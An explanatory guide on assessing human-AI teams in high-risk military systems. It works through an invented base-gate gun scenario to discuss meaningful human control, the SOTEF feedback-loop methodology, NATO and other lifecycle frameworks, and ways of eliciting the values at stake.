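# How to Assess Human-AI Teams in High-Risk Military Systems

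## What is assessed: the team of people and AI

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. In the armed forces, AI can help a ship's crew defend itself against incoming missiles, sort radar contacts into friendly and hostile, or respond to a cyber attack faster than any person could. People can die if the team fails, so somebody has to decide whether the system is fit for the job before it enters service. Assessment means collecting and weighing the evidence for that decision. Legal reviewers, test engineers, commanders and human-factors specialists (who study how people work with equipment) all do part of it.

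### A gun at a gate

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues give an example from the Dutch research organisation TNO, in which an urban base has been under attack for several months. The attackers drive cars that look like civilian traffic, carry large quantities of explosives and accelerate as they near the entry gate. Buildings and staff are close by, and the guards have very little time to respond even when they recognise an attack.

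The base commander therefore authorises RivalReveal, a set of remotely activated, rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. The guns work at several levels of autonomy. A guard can command them to fire at a vehicle identified as hostile, or they can fire "automatically" inside a predefined target zone once a guard has given orders. Space is tight, and base personnel will sometimes be in that zone. Harm to bystanders is the primary hazard. The guard may also mistake a hostile vehicle for a harmless one, or the reverse.

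The scenario contains no numbers. The following facts are inventions, added so that the example can carry calculations:

- 10,000 vehicles approach the gate each month, and 2 of them are attackers.
- The AI first flags a car when it is 150 metres from the gate.
- The car travels at 20 metres per second.
- The gun must stop an attacker before it comes within 40 metres.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

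Suppose the engineers test the AI on a large set of new images and it does well. They then know how often it flags the right cars in similar images, but not what will happen at the gate, because the guard decides whether to stop a flagged car.

The same model, with the same error rate, can provide a very different defence depending on the guard who uses it. One guard fires at everything the model flags. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another guard, after weeks of false flags, hesitates over a real one.

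In the National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee says that nobody can break a team's performance down into individual performances or calculate it by adding them up. Contrary to a common assumption, the committee also judges that people and AI together will do better than either alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and exert control over it in time. A model's test score does not show whether people can do any of these things.

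A better model can even leave the crew less able to cope when it fails. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, cites what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the better the automation, the less likely people are to take over successfully when they need to, because they have been out of the loop for too long and their skills have faded.

A bench test also leaves out the surroundings in which the system will be used. Schraagen imagines a coalition commander who must decide in the middle of a conflict whether to use an AI system that another country developed. Experts confirm that the system was tested thoroughly. But even if it passed elsewhere with a different crew, the test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and the commander may not understand the system well enough to trust it.

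Model tests are still useful, although passing them is not sufficient. If the AI cannot tell a delivery van from a car bomb, crew training is unlikely to make up for this, and a bench test is a cheap way to find the problem.

Some researchers dislike calling people and AI a "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads users about what a machine can deliver, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear the human is in charge. The National Academies committee accepts that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but keeps the word because it draws attention to how much each member depends on the others. The committee also denies that teammates must have equal authority. The choice of word matters little for assessment. RivalReveal may be closer to a tool than to a colleague, but the outcome at the gate still depends on both the guard and the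 gun.

### The organisation, the lifecycle and the risk

The guard is the last of many people who affect the outcome. Engineers chose the images of "hostile vehicles" used to train the AI, planners drew the target zone, trainers prepared the guard, and the commander authorised the arrangement. The wider unit of assessment is the socio-technical system, meaning the people, machines, organisation, rules and surroundings that produce an outcome. Military decisions are spread especially widely across such a system. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis with 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack.

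Some of the best remedies are changes outside the AI, which testing the model alone would not reveal. For example, rerouting a footpath so that fewer staff cross the target zone might protect bystanders more than months of work on the classifier.

The assessment also covers the system's whole lifecycle, from initial design to decommissioning. Early decisions constrain later ones. The attackers may switch from cars to motorcycles, new guards arrive, and views about acceptable harm shift, so a favourable assessment goes out of date. To address this, the TNO group proposes the Socio-Technical Feedback (SOTEF) loop, a methodology with linked feedback loops for governance, design, development and operation.

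Heijnen and colleagues recommend their method above all for high-risk applications. They define risk as the likelihood of unintentional harm of any kind, whether social, psychological, physical or technical, so high risk means that such harm is very likely. Engineers more often multiply likelihood by severity. Taken literally, the definition would make a gate that constantly annoys innocent drivers high-risk, while a gate that very occasionally kills one might not qualify. That can't be what they intend, since they worry elsewhere about severe violations of values and refer to "serious harm" in their glossary. But a threshold for serious harm doesn't show how severe each harm is, so an assessor does better to record likelihood and severity separately. The definition also excludes intentional harm, such as shooting the right driver, and whether that is lawful is a matter for separate legal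 review.

### Aids that advise and systems that act

A person operating a drone remotely may make every decision about targets and force. By contrast, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a human activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The US Department of Defense makes the same distinction. As Schraagen reads its directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the target after activation and autonomous if the system does, even if the operator can override the system. RivalReveal seems to be semi-autonomous when the guard orders each shot and autonomous when the guard gives the order in advance.

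The label "decision aid" offers limited reassurance because, as van Diggelen and colleagues point out, software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may well lead people further down the chain to use force. They also doubt that there is a clear boundary between decision aids and systems that make decisions. A guided torpedo merely carries out a decision that its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain kind of ship has slightly more latitude, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still.

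Time matters as much as formal authority. If the guard sees a flag but has no time to look at the car, the AI has in effect made the decision, even if the manual gives the guard that authority.

### Meaningful human control

The safeguard meant to prevent this is usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 originally defined it as the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

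In the theory of moral responsibility developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this theory, let the process include machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

The first is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For the gate it comes to a pair of conditionals:

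- If the car were not an attacker, the system would not classify it as one.
- If the car were an attacker, the system would classify it as one.

The word "would" is important because a system can get every test case right and still fail. For example, a classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An AI that had learned to recognize the dust on the attackers' usual road instead of the cars would have the same defect.

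Tracking requires a system to respond to people's reasons as well as to facts. The commander wants to stop attackers and also to spare bystanders, so if a colleague walks into the line of fire, the reasons have changed and the system's behaviour must be able to change with them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI agents, distinguishes proximal from distal reasons. On its account, a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. For example, a gun that obeys the guard's order to fire may track the guard's proximal reasons but fail to track the commander's distal ones, if the shot defeats the purpose for which the commander installed it.

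The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intent. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the machine. Nobody satisfies the condition, because the same person must meet both parts. Tracing is mainly meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, rather than to find someone to blame afterwards.

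Control in this sense does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control, and is culpable for that reason.

### The objection that nobody can test for it

Many people suspect that meaningful human control is a requirement every developer can claim to meet, and that it therefore excludes nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves began from the complaint that designers and policy-makers lacked a detailed theory of it. Heijnen and colleagues still found no consensus on how to put it into practice. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the concept falls short in military settings and proposes meaningful human command as a replacement.

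Diplomacy has not settled how humans must control autonomous weapons. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a group of government experts agreed by consensus in September 2026 on a text that requires control and human judgement. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Turkey, according to another United Nations transcript, denied that this wording sets any new legal standard or requires constant direct control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

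The reply is that an assessor need not test the phrase as a whole, because it comes apart into pieces that are easier to check. A NATO working group, whose results the National Academies committee summarises, held that a person in control needs:

- freedom of choice;
- the ability to affect the system's behaviour;
- time to engage with the system and alter that behaviour;
- sufficient understanding of the situation;
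- the ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it.

At the gate, a tester can measure the time between the flag and the last useful moment to intervene. A tester can also stop an exercise, ask the guard what the gun will do next, and score the answer. Other lists overlap with this one. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), on army command and control, adds explicit and validated rules of engagement and the ability to monitor the system's reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross, commenting in August on the UN experts' draft before its last changes, likewise found "specific measures" under the general requirement of human judgement and control (ICRC, 2026).

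This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Timing the guard with a stopwatch measures how much time he or she has, but doesn't establish how much is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that somebody must set a threshold for how reliably a system should respond, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should track. The vague part of the phrase becomes a set of thresholds that somebody has to choose openly and defend.

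### All machine autonomy has bounds

Schraagen rejects the view that control and autonomy contradict each other, which would mean that no test could find both in one weapon. He thinks it rests on a mistaken idea of autonomy. He draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is always bounded, meaning that people reason sensibly within a simplified model of the world because the world itself is too complex for them. Schraagen considers machines autonomous only in the same limited way. No present weapon is autonomous under strict definitions, which require a system to set its own goals, but the US definition covers even naval guns from the 1970s. These guns contain no AI and fire at whatever matches the limits of speed and angle that their operators have set.

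He therefore separates platform autonomy, the capacity to select and engage targets, from mission autonomy, which covers what the system should do and within which constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to people, who at the gate set the boundaries of the target zone, the class of vehicle and the hours of operation. People can thus exercise control even when nobody approves each shot.

The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that having control before activation does not show that none is needed afterwards. Schraagen accepts this as stated, but he holds that if a weapon makes surprising choices after activation, then somebody tested it badly and it should not be in use. That reply depends heavily on testing, and Schraagen himself is among those who warn that test conditions often differ from real ones. Testing also can't remove the trade-off between time and information. A guard who gives the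 order at dawn does not know who will be crossing the zone at noon. van Diggelen and colleagues note that control in advance leaves time for moral deliberation but relies on less accurate information, while people exercising control in the moment have the information but may lack the time.

Bounded autonomy is still a useful idea for an assessor, since it directs attention to the limits, to the people who set them and to whether they hold outside the test range. Whether they are tight enough remains to be shown for each system. The work goes roughly in this order, with returns to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up a problem:

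1. Choose a method that suits the system, and arrange for findings to reach the people who can act on them.
2. State the goals of the mission and the values at stake.
3. Divide the tasks between people and machine, and name who answers for each.
4. Write requirements for human control that a test could show to be unmet.
5. Look for ways in which the team could fail.
6. Test the team under realistic conditions.
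7. Decide whether the system may be used, and within what limits.
8. Configure it for the actual site, watch it in service and reassess it when something changes.

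## Choosing a methodology and setting up its feedback loops

Heijnen and colleagues' SOTEF loop is a methodology, here meaning a framework that an organisation fills with methods suited to its own case. They do not think one method could suit every military AI system, because the systems differ too much in their goals, tasks, and legal and social settings. Users of the loop identify the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) that a system must respect, and make sure that it can do so. They then let people at every level comment on how the system behaves and propose changes. This feedback is essential because, in the group's view, no choice of methods can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation.

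### The four loops

Heijnen and colleagues rank the feedback loops by speed, from governance (slowest) through design and development to operation (fastest), but they don't give a duration for each.

**Governance.** Legislators and policymakers, advised by lawyers and other experts, decide what military AI may be used for and under which principles. They draw on existing law, standards and policy, and on experience with systems already in service, to set the rules everyone else works within. For RivalReveal, this loop includes the legal review of the guns. The methods for this loop already exist, mostly committees and debates, but legislators and policymakers often use them only once. Lessons from particular systems reach them haphazardly, usually after a public event. AutoPractices' *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency* recommends governance that starts from the everyday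 practices of the people involved.

**Design.** Military authorities, future users and experts in human-AI interaction start with the problem and the setting in which they hope to use AI, and end with written requirements for the whole team, including the roles, tasks and responsibilities of people and machine. People from the governance loop also take part, to check that the design can operate within the law.

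Heijnen and colleagues see two main difficulties in this loop: deciding who takes part and with what responsibility, and then getting the participants to turn values into requirements that a developer can build. For example, the participants may want the AI to warn an operator of danger, but a developer can't build the warning until they have defined safety and explained how the AI could assess it. In the gate example, an engineer can't implement "protect bystanders" until somebody has decided whether a guard sheltering behind a concrete block counts as in the line of fire.

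**Development.** Engineers turn the agreed design into a working AI, while others prepare the organisation by writing procedures and training courses. The loop should deliver trained people as well as software. It also includes verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks whether it behaves as intended. Both are hard to do reliably. It is also hard to translate a specification into software without losing the ethical and legal reasons behind it.

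A developer can settle a moral question without noticing it. Suppose the AI gives each car a score between 0 and 1, and the specification doesn't state the score at which it should flag a car. If an engineer picks 0.9 instead of 0.6, the AI will miss more attackers but put fewer innocent drivers at risk of being shot. That choice belongs to the commander and the legal adviser. Heijnen and colleagues therefore want designers to mark where developers do and don't have latitude, and to give them a way to report a requirement they cannot meet.

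**Operation.** Guards, commanders and trainers receive the finished system, configure it for the site and use it. The outputs are what happens at the gate and people's observations of it. Control in this loop includes direct intervention and also reviews before, during and after a mission, which matter when nobody has time to intervene. The main difficulty is a lack of methods for configuration. Heijnen and colleagues think people neglect the configuration period because they argue about either how to design a system or how it should operate, and forget that there is usually time in between.

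### How decisions travel inward and experience travels back

Decisions in a slower loop set limits for the faster ones. For example, RivalReveal's legal reviewers might find that a gun could keep firing after it loses its video link to the guard, and insist that it stop. The designers would turn this into a requirement with a time limit, the developers would build and test an automatic cut-off, and the guards would practise what to do when the cut-off stops the gun. Heijnen and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which weapon reviews lead to requirements for the operator's interface and for automatic responses to failures.

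Lessons from use also have to get back to developers, designers and policymakers. Suppose the guards discover that the link drops, leaving the gate undefended, whenever a tall lorry stops beside the mast. If they log the problem, the developers may be able to fix it by moving an antenna. If that doesn't work, the designers can add a second link. Policymakers may need to reconsider the rule if every base has the same problem. Designers can also influence governance before anything goes wrong, because a new application of AI may raise questions that existing rules don't answer.

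This difference in speed is a problem because attackers can switch from cars to motorcycles within a week, and legislators cannot change a law nearly that fast. A sensible arrangement is to let people at the site restrict the system's use immediately, but require approval from outside the site to relax a restriction. The commander could then switch off automatic fire the same afternoon, but could not enlarge the target zone without a new review. Heijnen and colleagues allow for the first part of this arrangement, as they expect that people will sometimes decide not to use the AI in a particular operation because the context has changed.

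Feedback from operation can also be lopsided, because only 2 of the 10,000 vehicles each month are attackers. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 1% of the harmless vehicles and misses 10% of the attackers:

- False flags: 1% of 9,998 is about 100 a month.
- Missed attackers: 10% of 2 is 0.2 a month, or between 2 and 3 a year.

The guards will complain about false flags every day, but the base will find out about misses only a few times a year, and each time people may have died. An organisation that relies on this feedback would therefore tend to make the AI less sensitive. To correct for this, the base would have to create its own evidence about misses, for example by sending people posing as attackers through the gate during exercises with the gun disarmed.

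Setting up a loop therefore involves more than drawing an arrow between two boxes. Heijnen and colleagues warn that a functioning loop doesn't arise naturally, and that the people in it need the right information at the right moment and the power to act on it. For each link, it helps to write down:

- what event triggers a report;
- who sends it and who receives it;
- what the recipient has the authority to change;
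- how soon the recipient must answer.

At the gate, the entry for a near miss might require the guard to report it to the base's safety officer before the end of the shift. The safety officer could suspend automatic fire and would have to send the developers a copy of the report within a day.

Under the methodology, responsibilities depend on which methods an organisation selects and who must take part in them, not on fixed duties for each profession. A method's developers are responsible for explaining its strengths and limits, and those who choose to apply it are accountable for the consequences. People with an overview of the system in its setting should direct the regular reviews. For RivalReveal, that probably rules out both the manufacturer, which doesn't observe the gate every day, and the guard, who doesn't see the software.

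### What to put in the loops

Heijnen and colleagues list 15 methods and functions that an organisation can use in its feedback loops. Methods are procedures that people carry out, such as analysing requirements. Functions are capabilities that some part of the system must have. For example, the people who govern a system may need it to explain its behaviour, because they might have to answer for what it does.

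The list gives four main features of each entry. The component is the part of the socio-technical system that the entry acts on, such as the AI, the people, the surroundings or the human-machine interaction. The response time is the delay between an act of control and the behaviour it is meant to influence. It is "immediate" if under ten seconds, "medium" if between ten seconds and a day, and "long" if over a day. The human actor is whoever exercises the control, and the feedback mechanism is how people monitor the result so that they can adjust the control.

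Eleven of the 15 entries have a long response time, two have a medium one and two are immediate. At the gate, an attacker's car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 5.5 seconds to cover the 110 metres between the first flag and the point by which the gun must have stopped it. Only an immediate form of control can affect what happens to a car once it has been flagged, so all the others must already be in place.

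Here are four of the entries, one from each loop:

| Entry | Loop | Component | Response time | Human actor | Feedback mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting use context | Governance | Legal context | Long | Legislators and policymakers | Law enforcement |
| Shaping infrastructure | Design | Surroundings | Long | Military planners | Incident management system |
| Selecting training data | Development | AI | Long | AI engineers | Explainable AI |
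| Adaptive automation | Operation | Interaction | Immediate | Operator | Adjustable work agreements, explaining displays |

**Restricting use context.** Heijnen and colleagues give the example of a ban on using an AI system in urban environments. The base in their scenario is urban, so that ban would end the RivalReveal project before design began. A milder rule might allow the guns only in a marked zone with warning signs. Law enforcement can show whether somebody has broken the rule, but to judge whether the rule is a good one, legislators would also need casualty figures from bases with and without such guns.

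**Shaping infrastructure.** One example is a fence around the AI's workplace. At the gate, planners could put up concrete barriers that force cars to weave, limiting them to 10 metres per second. This would double the time available to 11 seconds. To gain as much time by improving the AI, engineers would have to make it flag cars at 260 metres instead of 150. The barriers would also move the problem just past the threshold from "immediate" to "medium", but this matters little because, as Heijnen and colleagues note, response time is relative and depends on the operation. The incident log should show whether the barriers work and whether they create new problems, such as a queue of civilian cars inside the target zone.

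**Selecting training data.** Engineers assemble images of representative "hostile vehicles", but a year at the gate would provide only 24 attackers among 120,000 approaches. The engineers will need staged or simulated attacks, and these may share some accidental giveaway, like the snow in the wolf photographs. Explainable AI, a family of techniques for finding which features influenced a model's output, may reveal such a giveaway. The engineers still depend on the guards to tell them that attackers have started using motorcycles, so this entry needs a second source of feedback from the operation loop.

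**Adaptive automation** changes how much the machine does depending on the situation and the operator's workload. On a quiet morning the guard orders every shot. If three flagged cars approach together, the gun might handle one under a work agreement, a set of rules that the guard and the system's designers settled beforehand because nobody can negotiate the handover in 5.5 seconds. The weakness is that the gun would gain autonomy at the busiest moments, when staff may be running across the zone. The agreement should therefore also require the gun to hold fire and return the decision to the guard whenever it detects a person in the way.

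The list also lacks a trial of the trained guard with the gun, so an assessor who chose only from its 15 entries would omit what may be the most important evidence. Four entries belong wholly or partly to the development loop: selecting training data, auditing algorithms, engineering norms into the software, and writing an ethical goal function, which encodes moral values for the AI to pursue. All four act on the AI alone, although Heijnen and colleagues expect the same loop to prepare the organisation and to validate people and AI together.

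### Other ways to map the lifecycle

Other researchers and governments have divided the same subject differently. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, compares three of these divisions. Boardman and McNeish work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, but the paper does not represent the ministry's policy.

They describe the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues, as perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature. It is a grid. The three rows are layers of control: governance, socio-technical and technical. The three columns are periods: before, during and after deployment. Verdiesen and colleagues developed it for autonomous weapons, but Boardman and McNeish think it applies to other military AI, and also that an assessor can use it for a single deployment as well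 as for a whole lifecycle. Filled in for the gate, it might look like this:

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review of the guns | Rules of engagement; legal advice to the commander | Review of whether the policy on such guns has worked |
| Socio-technical | Training of guards; division of tasks | Record of who answers for each order to fire | Analysis of near misses; review of the training |
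| Technical | Tests; checks on the training images | Limits on zone and hours; watch for unexpected behaviour | Use of the footage to retrain the AI |

The grid makes omissions easy to spot. If nobody can name an activity for one of the nine cells, the assessor should ask why. The grid therefore suits an auditor or legal reviewer from outside who has little time. But a full grid does not show whether findings move from one cell to another. The base might analyse every near miss carefully and never pass the results to the people who train the guards.

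In 2020 the United Kingdom submitted a different picture, called the "sunrise" diagram for its shape, to the UN experts on autonomous weapons. Its inner band divides the life of a weapon, including the cycle by which forces select and attack targets, into six stages. A middle band gives examples of activities in each stage, and an outer band shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram is meant to mark "touchpoints", the places where people can control the weapon or make later control possible.

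This shows how many people are involved and how varied they are, which helps a diplomat or policymaker who has been thinking only of the person at the trigger. It can also help an assessor draw up a first list of people to interview. But counting touchpoints doesn't measure control. Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal" human control, where an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy although they have too little time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. A diagram crowded with such people would look reassuring, so the assessor still has to find out what the person at each touchpoint could actually have changed.

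The third map is the work of HFM-330, a NATO research group that studied human control for four years. As Boardman and McNeish describe its lifecycle, law, policy, doctrine, organisational culture and the operational environment influence five stages:

1. Design and development.
2. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation.
3. Training, rehearsal and mission planning.
4. Execution of the mission.
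5. Debrief.

These stages closely match how a defence project already runs, so a project manager or test engineer can add work to them without reorganising anything. During design, the team treats the loss of human involvement as a risk in its own right, and updates its estimate as it reviews the division of tasks and the results of usability tests. Testers check compliance with the requirements, and also assess whether the human role is appropriate across the full range of intended uses and remains so when the system operates alongside other systems. At the debrief, people examine how the crew used the technology as well as how it performed. Boardman and McNeish think this matters most just after a system enters service, after engineers retrain a model and when the system moves to a new environment.

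The lifecycle also includes a stage between testing and use, when commanders prepare their people and set the limits for a particular mission. SOTEF calls this configuration and places it in the operation loop. The group later drafted example requirements based on the conditions for human control, so its work is more immediately useful than the SOTEF chapter to someone writing a contract.

The group's final report is the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), released on 14 January 2026. It distinguishes real-time from prior control, control by one person from control shared by many, and direct from indirect control. For example, an order at dawn to fire at any flagged car in the zone would be prior and direct control, while moving the footpath would be prior and indirect.

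The report also presents 17 potential methods for securing human control. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, they cover technical design practices, measures of situation awareness (how accurately a person perceives, understands and can predict events) and organisational training. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* reports that the group sees no universal solution and hopes the methods will provide a basis for further research. An assessor who adopts one still needs evidence that it works for their system.

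The group uses a "holistic bowtie model" to show how these methods affect one another. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter co-written by several members of the NATO group, presents the model. It connects a person's work with a machine to organisations, societies and systems as large as the Earth and space. This breadth is useful to somebody planning national policy or a research programme, who might otherwise overlook how a change in the law affects the training of a single crew. The outermost levels will probably be of little use to a reviewer assessing one gate.

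Boardman and McNeish point out that people may have control over each system separately but lose it when the systems interact. An assessment of a single system can miss this problem under any of these schemes. Suppose the base later connects RivalReveal to a drone that also flags suspicious cars. The guard may treat two flags as independent confirmation when the gun's AI has copied the drone's flag. Each system could pass its own review, so the connection between them needs a review as well.

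### How much evidence there is

All four approaches require control to extend over the whole lifecycle and include the organisation around the machine. That conclusion may well be right, but the agreement is weaker support for it than it appears, because the approaches come from one research community refining a shared idea. Marlijn Heijnen and Jurriaan van Diggelen, two of the researchers behind SOTEF, were members of HFM-330, and van Diggelen and Boardman also helped write the bowtie chapter. The gate scenario comes from an earlier NATO activity on human control. Boardman and McNeish credit the oversight framework partly to Filippo Santoni de Sio, whose conditions of tracking and tracing SOTEF is meant to put into practice.

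Heijnen and colleagues argue for SOTEF and illustrate it with the gate scenario, which they walk through in a few paragraphs. They report no measurements and do not compare a project that used the loops with one that did not. When they wrote, they were still applying the methodology to realistic cases to refine its methods and test their usability. They also expected the Dutch ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, to extend the list of methods.

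Early in the chapter, they write that SOTEF offers "validated methods", but soon afterwards they write that the methods its loops require still need to be developed and evaluated. Both statements can be true, of different methods. Value-sensitive design, an approach for building stakeholders' values into technology, has a literature going back decades, whereas the group admits that methods for configuration are missing. The group also accepts that no single method guarantees ethical behaviour over time, and says it is assuming that a combination will do better. That seems reasonable, but methods can also interfere with one another. For instance, reading more elaborate explanations on the display might take up the extra seconds that the concrete barriers had given the guard.

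An even greater weakness is that SOTEF depends on willingness, openness and harmony among the participants, ideals that Heijnen and colleagues concede people rarely achieve in practice. A campaign group may stay away because it fears that the armed forces will use its presence as an endorsement. Others lack the time or money to attend. The researchers hope to learn how to involve people who are seldom consulted, such as citizens in the area of a mission.

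At the gate, those citizens are the drivers, who make up nearly all of the traffic and risk being shot by mistake. They have a strong claim to know what makes the AI flag a car, but the commander has an equally strong reason to keep it secret, because an attacker who knew could avoid being flagged. One way to handle this conflict is to ask local people what they would accept, such as how often the guards may stop a harmless driver, and have an independent reviewer with security clearance check the technical details on their behalf.

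These gaps don't rule out SOTEF, since the alternatives have similar ones. Boardman and McNeish conclude that significant work remains before there are specific methodologies and good practice for human control. But given the lack of results, an assessor should treat a project's use of SOTEF as evidence that people have asked sensible questions, not that the guard and the gun will perform well together.

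The choice depends largely on when the assessor joins and how much they can change. SOTEF suits somebody who joins at the start and has enough authority to bring lawyers, designers and guards together repeatedly. Schraagen's coalition commander, who must decide in mid-conflict about a system from another country, cannot change its design and would learn more by going through the nine cells of the oversight grid and asking the supplier for evidence on each. For RivalReveal, where the base still controls the site, the training and the rules, a good combination would be SOTEF to organise the work, the HFM-330 stages to schedule it, and the grid to check occasionally for gaps.

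Whichever scheme the base adopts, an assessor can test whether its feedback works without waiting for research on the methodology. The assessor picks several near misses from the log and traces who received each report, how long it took to reach them, what they decided and whether anyone told the guards. A decision to change nothing is acceptable if somebody with the right authority made it and recorded the reason. If the reports go no further than the log, the assessor should not accept a promise that experience in service will correct a weakness the team already knows about.

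## Making goals and values explicit

The SOTEF design loop can turn "use the gun responsibly" into requirements only after somebody has written down what RivalReveal should achieve for the base, what the base must protect, and which of these matters more when they conflict.

Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) point out in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* that armed forces specify constraints, such as rules of engagement, but rarely state the values at stake or relate them to the goals of the mission. The crew then has to work these out under pressure.

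For the gate, a first attempt might look like this (all of it invented):

| Value | Statement for the designers | What people may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the base | The gun can stop a car at least 40 metres from the gate. | How many wrongful shots this is worth |
| Safety of bystanders | The gun holds fire while it detects a person in the line of fire. | Whether attackers could exploit this by sending somebody into the zone |
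| Fair treatment of drivers | The AI does not use a driver's apparent ethnicity. | Whether it may use the make of car, which can reveal the same thing |
| Respect for local people | Every driver passes a warning in the local language before reaching the zone. | Whether a sign is enough for people who cannot read |

The right-hand column matters most at this stage because everyone on the base will agree that bystanders should be safe, and disagreements will appear only when someone proposes a specific rule.

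### Who takes part

Elands and colleagues start by forming a team that includes every relevant group: legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, system engineers, AI developers and non-governmental organisations. They want each member to have a mandate to decide. The team first assesses the risks of unintentional harm from the system in its particular setting. It then defines the goals and values, and only after that considers whether the machine needs a formal model of them.

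Nobody on that list has to live near the gate. A humanitarian organisation could speak for the drivers, but the drivers didn't choose it. An elected town councillor has a better claim, but may fear being seen with the base commander. The base's local employees know the traffic well, but depend on the base for their wages. Since each has a flaw, the assessor should probably consult more than one, and also have someone other than a soldier interview drivers directly.

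Civilians won't all want the same thing either. A driver who passes the gate every morning may want the gun to hold fire whenever there is doubt, while a shopkeeper next to the gate may be more afraid of the bomb.

Giving the drivers' representative authority is harder than including them in the discussion. If the representative can only comment, the commander can note the objection and carry on. But the military is unlikely to give a civilian a veto over the defences of a base under attack. One compromise is to let the representative refer a disagreement to somebody above the commander, who must answer in writing.

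### Methods for finding out what people value

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed, combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies who is affected and which values are at stake. Empirical work examines what those people think and do. Technical work examines how particular features help or hinder the values. The method counts people who are affected by a system but never use it as indirect stakeholders, so it includes the drivers from the start.

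Each of the three investigations affects the other two. Suppose drivers say in interviews that they want a warning before anybody shoots, but a technical check shows that a warning triggered by the AI's flag would leave them only a few of the 5.5 seconds to react. The designers might then put a warning sign and a speed bump well before the 150-metre mark, where every driver would encounter them.

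All this could take months. For projects with less time, Heijnen and colleagues list rapid ethical deliberation, a method that Marc Steen and two co-authors published in 2021 for research and innovation projects. An afternoon session at the gate might examine one design decision from several ethical traditions. Participants could ask who would get hurt and how often, whether there is anything the guard may never do, whatever the result, and what sort of guard the arrangement would produce after six months. Such a session is much better than nothing, but it will only bring out the concerns of those who could attend.

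Asking people directly about their values is also limited because, as Heijnen and colleagues note, people often judge right and wrong through an emotional response and find it hard to put the underlying values into words. They suggest using scenarios, short written cases and virtual reality to help people express these values.

Elands and colleagues provide a suitable scenario. Refugees are walking towards a United Nations compound while dozens of small drones armed with grenades fly at it. The commander shoots down only the drones that are not above the refugees, until she loses the video feed showing where the refugees are. She can keep shooting and risk killing refugees, cease fire and let the drones through, or switch the counter-drone system to automatic. The automatic mode is designed to spare drones above people, but is less accurate than a skilled operator. Ceasing fire also endangers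 refugees, even though it looks cautious, because the first of them are about to reach the compound, where the drones will strike.

An interviewer can ask participants what they would do, then change one fact, such as making the automatic mode as accurate as the operator or placing the refugees an hour away. A participant who first says that civilians always come first may discover that they also care about who makes the decision.

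*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) favours virtual reality because people are bad at predicting how they will feel about future events. A companion paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), suggests measuring how pleasant or unpleasant each participant finds a simulated event at each moment and adding up the results. This seems worse than asking participants afterwards what they think. A justified shot would still be horrible to watch, and a designer could push the total either way by making the explosion or the dead driver more vivid. An assessor who uses simulations should show both kinds of error with equal care.

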